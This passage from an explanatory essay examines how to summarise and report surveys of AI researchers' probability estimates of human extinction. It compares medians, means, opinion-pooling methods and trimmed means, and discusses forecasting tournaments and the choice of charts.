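A reporter also can't safely add two medians. In 2022 the medians for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" were 10 and 5 percent. Adding them would suggest a 15 percent chance that advanced AI turns out badly. AI Impacts added the means to get a combined figure of 31 percent. Finding the median for the two outcomes together would require going back to the individual answers, adding each person's two numbers and taking the median of the totals.

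The 2019 figure of 2 percent is also uncertain evidence of a trend. Most of the respondents considered machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas the AI Impacts definition covers every task. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of people who saw the two definitions. They also combined all five outcomes into a single score, on which 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good". The score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that could be due to chance, although the median for an extremely bad outcome had fallen by more than half.

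### The upper half

A median of 5 percent puts no limit on how high the top half of the answers goes. The ten invented researchers from earlier had a median of 5 percent, with answers up to 70. Here are two other panels with the same median:

- 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5
- 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 100, 100, 100, 100

Nobody in the first panel gave an answer above 5 percent, while four people in the second are certain of extinction. Readers who know only the median can't tell which panel it describes. In a large group with a median of 5 percent, the mean could be as low as about 2.5 percent, if half the people answered 0 and half answered 5. It could also be as high as about 52.5 percent, if half answered 5 and half answered 100.

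This matters most to readers who want to know how much serious alarm there is in the field. About one in twenty respondents to question 1 answered 70 percent or more, and the median would be the same if they had all answered 6 percent. The median would also be the same if all of the roughly 620 people who answered 10 percent or more had answered 100 percent, although the mean would then be at least 47 percent.

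## Reporting the mean

Unlike the median, the mean depends on the size of every answer, including those in the upper half. For question 1 in 2023 it was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. The main argument for publishing the mean is that, under certain assumptions, someone with no opinion of their own should adopt it as their probability after reading all 1,321 answers.

### The linear pool

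Suppose a minister has to act on the answers of the ten invented researchers (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent). The minister assumes that one of them has the right probability but can't tell which, so treats each as equally likely to be right. The answer of 70 percent then has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and adds 0.1 × 70 = 7 points to the overall probability. The answer of 50 adds 5 points, the answer of 20 adds 2, and the two answers of 0 add nothing. All ten contributions add up to 16.3 percent, which is the mean of the answers.

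The same reasoning works for any number of respondents. If *n* people give the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, and each has a 1/*n* chance of being right, the probability of the event is

(1/*n*) × *p*₁ + (1/*n*) × *p*₂ + … + (1/*n*) × *p*ₙ = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Statisticians call this average a **linear pool**. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) sets out the general version, in which each expert has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. The ordinary mean gives every expert the same weight.

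The linear pool matters for decisions because an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that extinction or similar would be a loss of 1,000 units, and that a safety measure costing 100 units would remove the risk entirely. Six of the ten researchers put the risk below 10 percent, so they would reject the measure, while one would be indifferent and three would accept it. However, if the measure turns out to be unnecessary, the minister has wasted only 100 units, whereas if the researcher who said 70 percent is right, doing nothing has an expected loss of 700. Averaged over the ten researchers, the expected loss from doing nothing is 163 units, so the minister should buy the measure. A minister who used the median would put that loss at 50 units and reject the measure.

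Given the real answers to question 1, someone using the median would reject every such measure that costs between 5 and 16.2 percent of the loss it prevents.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give a justification that doesn't require anyone to be right. Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster could copy a respondent picked at random. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the linear pool offers the largest guaranteed improvement on doing that. The size of the improvement is the square of the standard deviation, which for question 1 is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.053, whatever happens:

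| Forecast | Penalty if there is no catastrophe | Penalty if there is one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random respondent's answer (average penalty) | 0.079 | 0.755 |
| The mean, 16.2% | 0.026 | 0.702 |
| The median, 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 |

The median is the best of the three if AI does not cause human extinction, but it is worse than a randomly chosen respondent's answer if AI does.

### Where the assumptions can fail

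Some respondents may be more likely to be right than others. If the minister thought the two most worried researchers were half as likely to be right as the rest, the pooled estimate would fall from 16.3 to 11.4 percent, which is still more than twice the median. The minister would need a reason to give those two answers less weight, such as evidence that the highest answers are errors.

The derivation also assumes that one respondent has the whole truth and the others add nothing. This is reasonable if people start from incompatible views, for instance if some think that machines can't escape human control and others think that they inevitably will. It fails when people hold different pieces of evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the mean, gives an example. Two experts start at 50 percent, each finds independent evidence against a claim,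 and each ends up at 25 percent. Each expert's evidence shifts the odds by a factor of three, so the combined evidence shifts them by a factor of nine, and the right conclusion is 10 percent. If both had started at 10 percent and risen to 25, the right conclusion would be 50. The mean is 25 percent in both cases.

The median is also 25 percent in both cases. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää makes this criticism of every method whose result always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, including the trimmed mean. The criticism is probably less serious for AI researchers than for, say, intelligence analysts with separate sources, because the researchers have mostly read the same papers and heard the same arguments.

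A minister with an informed opinion shouldn't simply adopt the linear pool. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* describes a decision-maker who consults experts because bringing in a personal judgement would be inappropriate. Most newspaper readers are in roughly that position, but a government with its own AI safety institute may not be.

The expected-loss argument holds only for quantities proportional to the probability, and some, such as the expected wait until a catastrophe, aren't. Suppose two experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and 20 percent a year. The mean is 10.5 percent, which implies an expected wait of about nine and a half years. But if one of the two is right, the expected wait is either 100 years or 5, and the average of those is 52.5. Anyone who wants an expected date should calculate one for each respondent and then average them.

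*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can estimate its odds from experience. In its view, the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If this is right, no summary of the survey answers belongs in a cost-benefit calculation. The mean then loses its main advantage over the median, and both only describe what researchers think.

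### The geometric mean of odds

Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling may be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. That is, it can give everybody a fair say without being a good way to find the most accurate probability. They think geometric pooling can be justified on epistemic grounds. For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

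The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20 percent becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. To pool *n* answers, one converts each to odds, multiplies them all together and takes the *n*th root:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), where *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)

The pooled probability is *O* / (1 + *O*). The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends thinking of this method as taking an ordinary average of the log odds.

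Supporters of the geometric mean of odds like the way it treats very low answers. If one expert says 20 percent and another says one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean is 10.05 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6 percent. If the second expert says one in a million instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, to 10.00 percent, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.05 percent. If experts only give such extreme numbers when they have strong evidence, a good method should be sensitive to how low they are.

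Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether researchers update on new evidence before or after their answers are pooled. Neyman and Roughgarden note that it has this property, called external Bayesianity, and that the linear pool doesn't. Suppose two researchers put the risk at 1 and 50 percent, and then an experiment gives a result that both consider half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each should halve their odds, which lowers their estimates to 0.5 and 33.3 percent. The geometric mean of odds falls from 9.1 to 4.8 percent in either order. The linear pool gives 14.6 percent if the answers are pooled before updating and 16.9 percent if they are pooled afterwards.

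A defender of the mean can reasonably reply that the inconsistency arises only if the weights stay equal after evidence favours one respondent over another. The researcher who said 1 percent thought the experiment's result more likely than the other did, so the result should raise that researcher's chance of being right from 50 to 57 percent. If the answers are weighted by these new chances, updating first and then pooling also gives 14.6 percent.

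When exactly one of several events must happen, the linear pool gives probabilities that add up to 100 percent without adjustment, while the geometric mean of odds may not. Suppose there are three such events, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the other two. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that the geometric mean of odds is then 32.5 percent for each event, which adds up to only 97.5 percent. Rescaling would fix the total, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

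Some practical evidence counts against the mean. One commenter on the post simulated experts who watch the same stream of information and stop at random moments. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so averaging the logarithms of the odds works better. The commenter also says that on single yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, both this method and the median consistently beat the mean. Unlike the question of extinction, those questions have answers that forecasters can learn from.

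It is also doubtful that a very low answer always reflects more evidence. The post gives the example of two hypothetical experts predicting the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10 percent to one particular sequence. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, although the first gave the more extreme number.

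Neyman and Roughgarden tie the choice of pooling method to which errors matter to the user of a forecast. The difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent counts for little under a squared penalty, which leads to the linear pool, but for a lot under a logarithmic penalty, which leads to the geometric method. The linear pool better suits a minister weighing a fixed loss, for whom the gap between 1 and 0.1 percent matters much less than the gap between 1 and 50 percent.

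### What to do with a zero

The geometric mean of odds fails when anyone answers 0, because the odds of that answer are 0 and so the product of all the odds is 0, whatever the other answers are. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and treats it as a way to protect each member of a group from outcomes that member detests. In a survey, the effect would let one respondent out of 1,321 decide the result. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) gives the veto effect as one reason to prefer linear pooling for combining experts' estimates.

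An answer of 100 percent causes the opposite problem, because its odds are infinite. According to Kauk, the answers to question 1 in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so calculating their geometric mean of odds would mean multiplying zero by infinity, which is undefined.

The usual remedy is to replace 0 with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on which one. For the panel of ten, which has two zeros:

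| Each 0 becomes | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.7% | 16.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 16.3% |
| One in a million | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| One in a billion | 0.3% | 16.3% |

Leaving out the two zeros gives 10.5 percent, so the analyst can get almost any result from 0 to 10 percent by changing only how the zeros are treated.

If a share *z* of the answers are zeros, making their replacement value a thousand times smaller divides the pooled odds by 1,000 to the power *z*. A quarter of respondents to the 2022 outcome question answered 0, so replacing their zeros with one in a million instead of one in a thousand would cut the pooled odds by more than four fifths. Nobody knows which number those respondents had in mind, and many probably had none. For a survey with so many typed zeros, this sensitivity to the replacement value is a strong reason against the method, though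 methodologists seem to see it as a technical nuisance.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric mean of odds to get a headline figure of 1.6 percent. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that could lead to a catastrophe with an out-of-control AI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. The ordinary mean of the results was 9.7 percent, six times the headline figure. Bates had to change answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99, so someone who answered 99.9 percent counted as more certain than someone who answered 100.

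Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Even if it is, the expected loss still depends on the mean of 9.7 percent, because most of the loss comes from the simulations in which the risk is high.

### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It leaves out a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. For the panel of ten, the results are:

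| Answers dropped at each end | Mean of the rest |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.3% |
| One | 11.6% |
| Two | 7.2% |
| Three | 5.5% |
| Four | 5% (the median) |

Zeros cause no problem for a trimmed mean, and one extreme answer has no effect on it. But whoever chooses how much to trim also chooses where the result falls between 16.3 and 5 percent. Trimming both ends equally also shifts the result when the distribution is skewed. Dropping one answer from each end of the panel removes a 0 and a 70, which lowers the result.

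Some evidence suggests that trimming makes forecasts more accurate. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* reports that a linear pool tends to become underconfident as the forecasters' opinions diverge. Its probabilities then lie too close to the middle of the scale, and removing the low and high forecasts improves them. If the same is true of extinction, 16.2 percent is too high. Nobody can check this, because it would require many similar events with known outcomes.

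The published figures for question 1 are enough to estimate what trimming would do. The lowest 5 percent of answers were all 0, so they add nothing to the mean. The highest 5 percent were between 70 and 100, so they add between 3.5 and 5 percentage points. If both groups are removed, the mean of the remaining 90 percent of answers is between 12.4 and 14.1 percent, which is still more than twice the median.

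### Mixed practice

AI Impacts uses different methods for different questions. To estimate when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047, the date they give in their abstract. Its height in any year is the mean of the respondents' probabilities for that year, so the method is a linear pool applied to every year.

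For extinction, Grace and colleagues chart both means and medians, but their text leads with medians "of 5% or 10%" and with the shares of respondents whose answers reached given thresholds. If they had treated the direct questions about extinction like the timeline questions, they would have led with the means. They also used Yuen's test, which is related to the trimmed mean, to check whether the expected dates had really changed between 2022 and 2023.

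Averaging probabilities is much safer than averaging dates. A respondent who thinks that high-level machine intelligence will never arrive counts as 0 in the average for every year. Whoever calculates a mean of dates has to turn "never" into a number or leave it out.

Müller and Bostrom left it out of their earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they approached about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited AI authors. They received 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked for the years by which it would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance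 of existing:

| Chance that it exists | Median year | Mean year | Respondents who chose "never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

Extreme answers could only be late dates, so a single respondent could move the mean a lot. With about 160 answers, one person who switched from 2040 to 5000 would push it back by about 18 years. The median was clearly the better choice for these dates, and Müller and Bostrom reported it in their abstract.

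Müller and Bostrom reported means for the question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, and pointed out that they had used medians in their other tables. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes. The worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", had a mean of 18 percent. The abstract gives a chance of about one in three that the outcome will be bad or extremely bad, which comes from adding the means for those two outcomes, 13 and 18 percent.

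Their 18 percent mean also depends on who answered. The means for existential catastrophe were 18 percent at the philosophy conference and 24 percent at the general intelligence conferences, but 6 percent among the Greek researchers and 8 percent among the most cited authors. The general intelligence conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so they influenced the overall mean the most. Weighting the four groups equally would lower it to 14 percent.

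### The influence of a few respondents

The common objection to reporting a mean of 16.2 percent is that a few very worried people produce it. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an extreme example. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth wrongly puts it at one in 10. The tenth person's answer accounts for almost all of the mean, which is one in 100 and would make the tickets look like an excellent investment.

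In another commenter's example, the person with the extreme answer is right. Ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine consider how long the sequence is and give a tiny probability. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in 10. The numbers look the same as in the lottery example, so nobody could tell from the answers alone whether to trust the tenth person.

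The answers to question 1 are much less lopsided than either example. The 47 percent of respondents who answered 10 percent or more, about 620 people, account for more than four fifths of the mean. If the 75th percentile was 20 percent, as it seems to have been, the top quarter, about 330 researchers, accounts for more than half of it.

The highest answers affect the mean out of proportion to their number, and supporters of the mean think they should. If eight of ten engineers thought a dam was fairly safe and the other two put the chance of a collapse at 50 and 70 percent, the people living below it would want to know about those two. Telling them that the median estimate was 5 percent would be accurate but not very useful. A cautious reader of the AI Impacts survey is in a similar position, provided that at least some of the worried researchers have good reasons. Even if the top 5 percent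 of answers were all mistakes and should have been 0, the mean would still be between 11 and 13 percent.

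## Reporting the whole spread of answers

The median and the mean each reduce 1,321 answers to one number. When experts are divided, some specialists in expert judgment would rather show how far apart the answers are than publish such a number.

### Experts with different theories

Expert elicitation means interviewing specialists to get carefully reasoned probabilities from them. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan draws on many such studies, on subjects from global warming to the cost of small nuclear reactors, and advises against combining the experts' answers. Morgan argues that if the experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

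Suppose half of a group thinks advanced AI is quite likely to escape human control, and puts the risk of extinction at 60 percent. The other half thinks machines will always remain tools, and puts the risk at 0. The mean is 30 percent. Someone who believed that figure would need a theory in which AI escapes about half as often as the first camp expects, and nobody in the group has one.

David Keith, who worked with Morgan on a 1995 study of climate experts, took up the same problem in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996). One difficulty is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If eight of ten oceanographers use one model and two use another, averaging their answers weights the models 80 to 20, but the head count doesn't show that the first model is four times as likely to be right. The linear pool treats the share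 as a probability because it assumes that every respondent is equally likely to be right.

The alternative is to work through the decision once for each expert. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests that differing judgments may reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse separately how each affects the result. For the minister with ten advisers and a safety measure that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the measure is worth its cost only if the risk is above 10 percent. This analysis shows the minister what the decision depends on but not which option to choose, and a defender of the mean can fairly object that the minister still has to choose one.

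Only part of Morgan's advice applies to the AI Impacts survey. Morgan picks experts to cover every major school of thought, and says that this differs from polling, which aims for a representative sample. The number of experts who hold each view therefore means little in a hand-picked group. AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at certain venues, so its counts give some indication of how common each view is, and the median and mean are legitimate descriptions of the field. The objection applies to concluding that the risk is 16 percent because researchers' mean answer was 16 percent.

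Morgan also doubts that every topic has experts who can predict it, especially when outcomes depend on how people and societies behave. Extinction from AI would depend a great deal on what companies and governments do. If nobody has the relevant expertise, the most informative thing about the answers may be their spread.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the best test of whether experts would still disagree after a proper argument. The institute recruited 169 people and asked them about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also lists answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures seem to be swapped. The experts included 32 AI specialists and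 15 people who study existential risk in general.

The question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. This definition is narrower than "extinction or similar", because a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI rule would not count. The narrower definition probably partly explains why the answers were lower than in the AI Impacts survey.

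Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for being right. That doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could collect a prize afterwards and a forecaster who correctly predicts survival would have to wait until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this problem of slow feedback before the tournament began. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

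The tournament had four stages, in which participants refined their own forecasts and arguments by working in teams. Superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments with each other only after months of work. Grace and colleagues list the final medians and their 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Group | Answers | Median risk by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
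| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 29 | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

Answers differed far more within each group than the medians did between groups. The individual forecasts are public, and the highest answer from a superforecaster is about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. Since nobody can answer more than 100 percent, at least one superforecaster must have put the risk at one in 100 billion or less. Others answered exactly 0. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far below that range. The general existential-risk experts agreed most, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more.

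So a report that "experts say 3 percent and superforecasters say 0.4" suggests two camps, when there were really two wide and overlapping distributions.

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, on a question whose outcome would not embarrass them in their lifetimes.

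The tournament's format may partly explain the disagreement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He also said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length, but concludes that the disagreement was real and strong.

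The superforecasters and AI experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts were closer to each other in their own estimates. Among the top fifth of each group, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts. But these medians come from only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another.

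In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and with AI risk as the only subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, here meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and half of those who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying new attention to AI.

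The two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*) that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

The two sides started from different pictures of the world, much as Morgan describes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. The average of those medians is about 2247, which represents neither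 group's view.

Averaging the probabilities gives 10 percent, but only the spread of answers shows whether research to settle the disagreement is worth paying for. In the minister's problem, the possible loss is 1,000 units and a measure that removes the risk costs 100. If all 22 people had said 10 percent, the measure would be just about worth its price, and there would be no disagreement for a study to settle. If 11 people said 0.12 percent and 11 said 20, the mean would be practically the same, but a study could reveal which side was right. The minister would then buy the measure if it was the concerned side, and otherwise skip it and accept an expected loss of 1.2 units. The average cost would be about 51 units instead of 100, so the study would be worth up to 49.

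No such study seems likely to be available soon. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 points to 21.5. Readers also can't rely on whichever group has the better record, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on near-term questions.

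### Drawing the answers

A reporter who decides to show the spread still has to choose how, and the choice affects what readers see.

A histogram on an ordinary scale gives each percentage point the same width. With bars ten points wide, the ten invented researchers (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent) form one tall bar of six people below 10 percent and four bars of one person each, which looks like a consensus with a few outliers. The effect is much stronger for the superforecasters, because estimates that differ by a factor of a million all fall in the same bar next to zero.

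On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the probability by ten. Four of the ten researchers fall in the step from 1 to 10 percent and another four in the step from 10 to 100 percent, which looks like an even split. The two answers of 0 have no place on the scale, since repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches zero. One option is to draw them at a tiny invented value, such as one in a quadrillion, but this makes them look like extreme outliers. Kauk instead draws every answer of 0.1 percent or less at the bottom of the axis, so someone who rules out extinction looks the same as someone who gives it one chance in a thousand. That seems the better choice for a survey in which many people typed 0 without meaning it precisely, provided the caption explains it.

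The logarithmic scale also compresses the high answers. On an axis from 0.1 to 100 percent, the range from 50 to 100 percent takes up a tenth of the length, the same as the range from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. On an ordinary axis, the range from 50 to 100 percent takes up half the length.

The choice of scale can even determine whether the gap between two groups grows or shrinks. For extinction by 2030, the tournament's medians were 0.0001 percent for superforecasters and 0.02 percent for AI experts. For 2100 they were 0.38 and 3 percent. Between the two dates, the gap grows from about 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points on an ordinary scale, but shrinks from a factor of 200 to a factor of about 8 on a logarithmic one. A minister comparing expected losses should use the difference in points, while the factor is probably better for judging how differently the groups think.

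The institute's charts of individual forecasts stop slightly above the 95th percentile. This keeps the low answers legible but leaves out the highest ones, including one superforecaster's initial forecast of a 21.9 percent chance of extinction by 2030.

Grace and colleagues chart the outcome question without grouping people. They draw each of 800 randomly chosen respondents as a thin vertical bar divided among the five outcomes, and sort the bars from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. The chart shows that the same person often has both hopes and fears, which a summary of the worst outcome alone cannot show. In 2023, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave the worst one at least 5 percent. Because the bars are sorted by overall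 optimism, the section for extremely bad outcomes goes up and down from one bar to the next, which makes it hard to read off how many people gave that outcome 10 percent or more.

Percentile ranges are the easiest display to put into words. For question 1 in 2023, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A range like this leaves out the most careless answers, but it doesn't show how the answers are spread within it. The range would be the same if half the respondents had said 0 and the other half 70. Five percentiles show the spread much better and still fit in one row of a table. As far as the published figures show, the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for question 1 were 0, about 1, 5, about 20 and 70 percent.

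A range also shows differences that an average would hide. Kauk put question 1 to 241 language models. Their mean answer was 10.2 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A person who asks a chatbot will probably get a number near 10 percent, whichever chatbot they use.

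### Disagreement, doubt and margin of error

A range written as "from x to y percent" can describe how much respondents disagree with each other, how unsure one respondent is of their own estimate, or how far the survey's median may be from the median of everyone who could have been surveyed.

The range from 0 to 70 percent reflects disagreement among researchers. Surveying more of them would measure that disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

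Each expert's own uncertainty is harder to see. Someone who answers 10 percent is unsure whether extinction will happen, but may also be unsure of the number, and might imagine changing it to 1 or 40 percent after a month's study. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends capturing this uncertainty for each expert. Each AI Impacts question on extinction collects only one number per expert, so the answers can't show it. If every expert answered 5 percent, the results would show no disagreement, even if all of them were guessing.

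Kauk did ask the language models for a 90 percent interval around their estimates. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but the upper ends of their intervals were higher, so disagreement between models fell while uncertainty apparently rose.

The margin of error measures uncertainty from sampling. The institute's intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new groups from the actual answers, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and works out the median of each. The interval holds the middle 95 percent of those medians.

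A rule of thumb gives nearly the same result. With *n* answers in ascending order, the 95 percent interval for the median runs from about √*n* places below the middle answer to about √*n* places above it. For the 29 AI experts, √*n* is about 5, so the interval runs from roughly the 10th answer to the 20th. About nine experts therefore answered below 0.49 percent and about nine above 10 percent, which together is more than half the group. For the 88 superforecasters, the interval runs from about the 35th answer to the 54th. Roughly three quarters of them answered outside the range of 0.10 to 0.75 percent, so a report that superforecasters' estimates lay in that range would be wrong about most of them.

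The margin of error around the median narrows as the sample grows, even if the respondents disagree. With 100 answers it covers the 40th to the 60th percentile, and with 10,000 it covers the 49th to the 51st. For the 1,321 answers to question 1, ranked from lowest to highest, it runs from about the 625th to the 697th. The 625th is almost certainly 5 percent, and the answers jump to 10 percent at about the 700th. So the margin extends almost no distance below the median of 5 percent, and its upper end is close to the jump to 10 percent, although the answers range from 0 to 100 percent.

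Grace and colleagues' forecast for high-level machine intelligence has a narrower confidence interval in 2023 than in 2022, but they warn in the caption that this comes from the larger sample, not from researchers' predictions converging.

Confusing the spread of individual answers with a range for the median can reverse a comparison between surveys. The AI Impacts survey's "5 percent (0 to 70)" gives the spread of answers, while "3 percent (0.49 to 10)" for the tournament's AI experts gives a range for the median. Reading both as spreads of answers makes the AI Impacts group look divided and the tournament's experts fairly united, even though the tournament's experts gave answers from far below 0.1 percent to near certainty.

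### Two sentences and a headline

The 2023 answers to question 1 can be reported with their spread in a single sentence. A version for general readers could avoid statistical terms:

In one survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About half said 5 percent or less, and nearly half said 10 percent or more, including about one in twenty who said at least 70 percent.

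Readers who are used to statistics might prefer the percentiles:

In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

The first sentence is better for most purposes because it shows how many people hold each view. The second is shorter, and readers can't mistake its range for a margin of error because it is given as a range of answers. Neither gives the mean, which someone weighing costs against risks would want added.

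A range makes a bad headline. "AI researchers put extinction risk at 0 to 70%" sounds as if the researchers had jointly settled on a vague estimate, and a reader who takes the midpoint will come away with 35%, seven times the median and more than twice the mean. An editor may also object that a headline has room for only one number, though this one is only six characters longer than it would be with "5%".

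If the headline must have one number, the share of respondents above a threshold shows more of the disagreement than the median or the mean. Readers can infer from "nearly half of AI researchers" that the others answered differently, while "5 percent" and "16 percent" both sound like a shared verdict. The rest of the spread can go in the first paragraph, regardless of how readers react to disagreement among experts.

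The objection is stronger for a chart of several survey rounds or a table comparing many groups, where a full distribution for every entry would be unreadable. But a table usually has room for one more column, and the range of the middle 50 percent of answers would be a good choice for it.

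## Keeping the numbers out of headlines

Some AI researchers think survey estimates of the probability that AI will end or cripple humanity shouldn't make headlines, whichever summary a reporter chooses. In their view, the survey behind these estimates records quick guesses about a question that its organisers framed badly.

### The critics' objections

When Grace and colleagues released the 2023 results in January 2024, many news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people AI Impacts had invited to take part.

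Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He said many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answers to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

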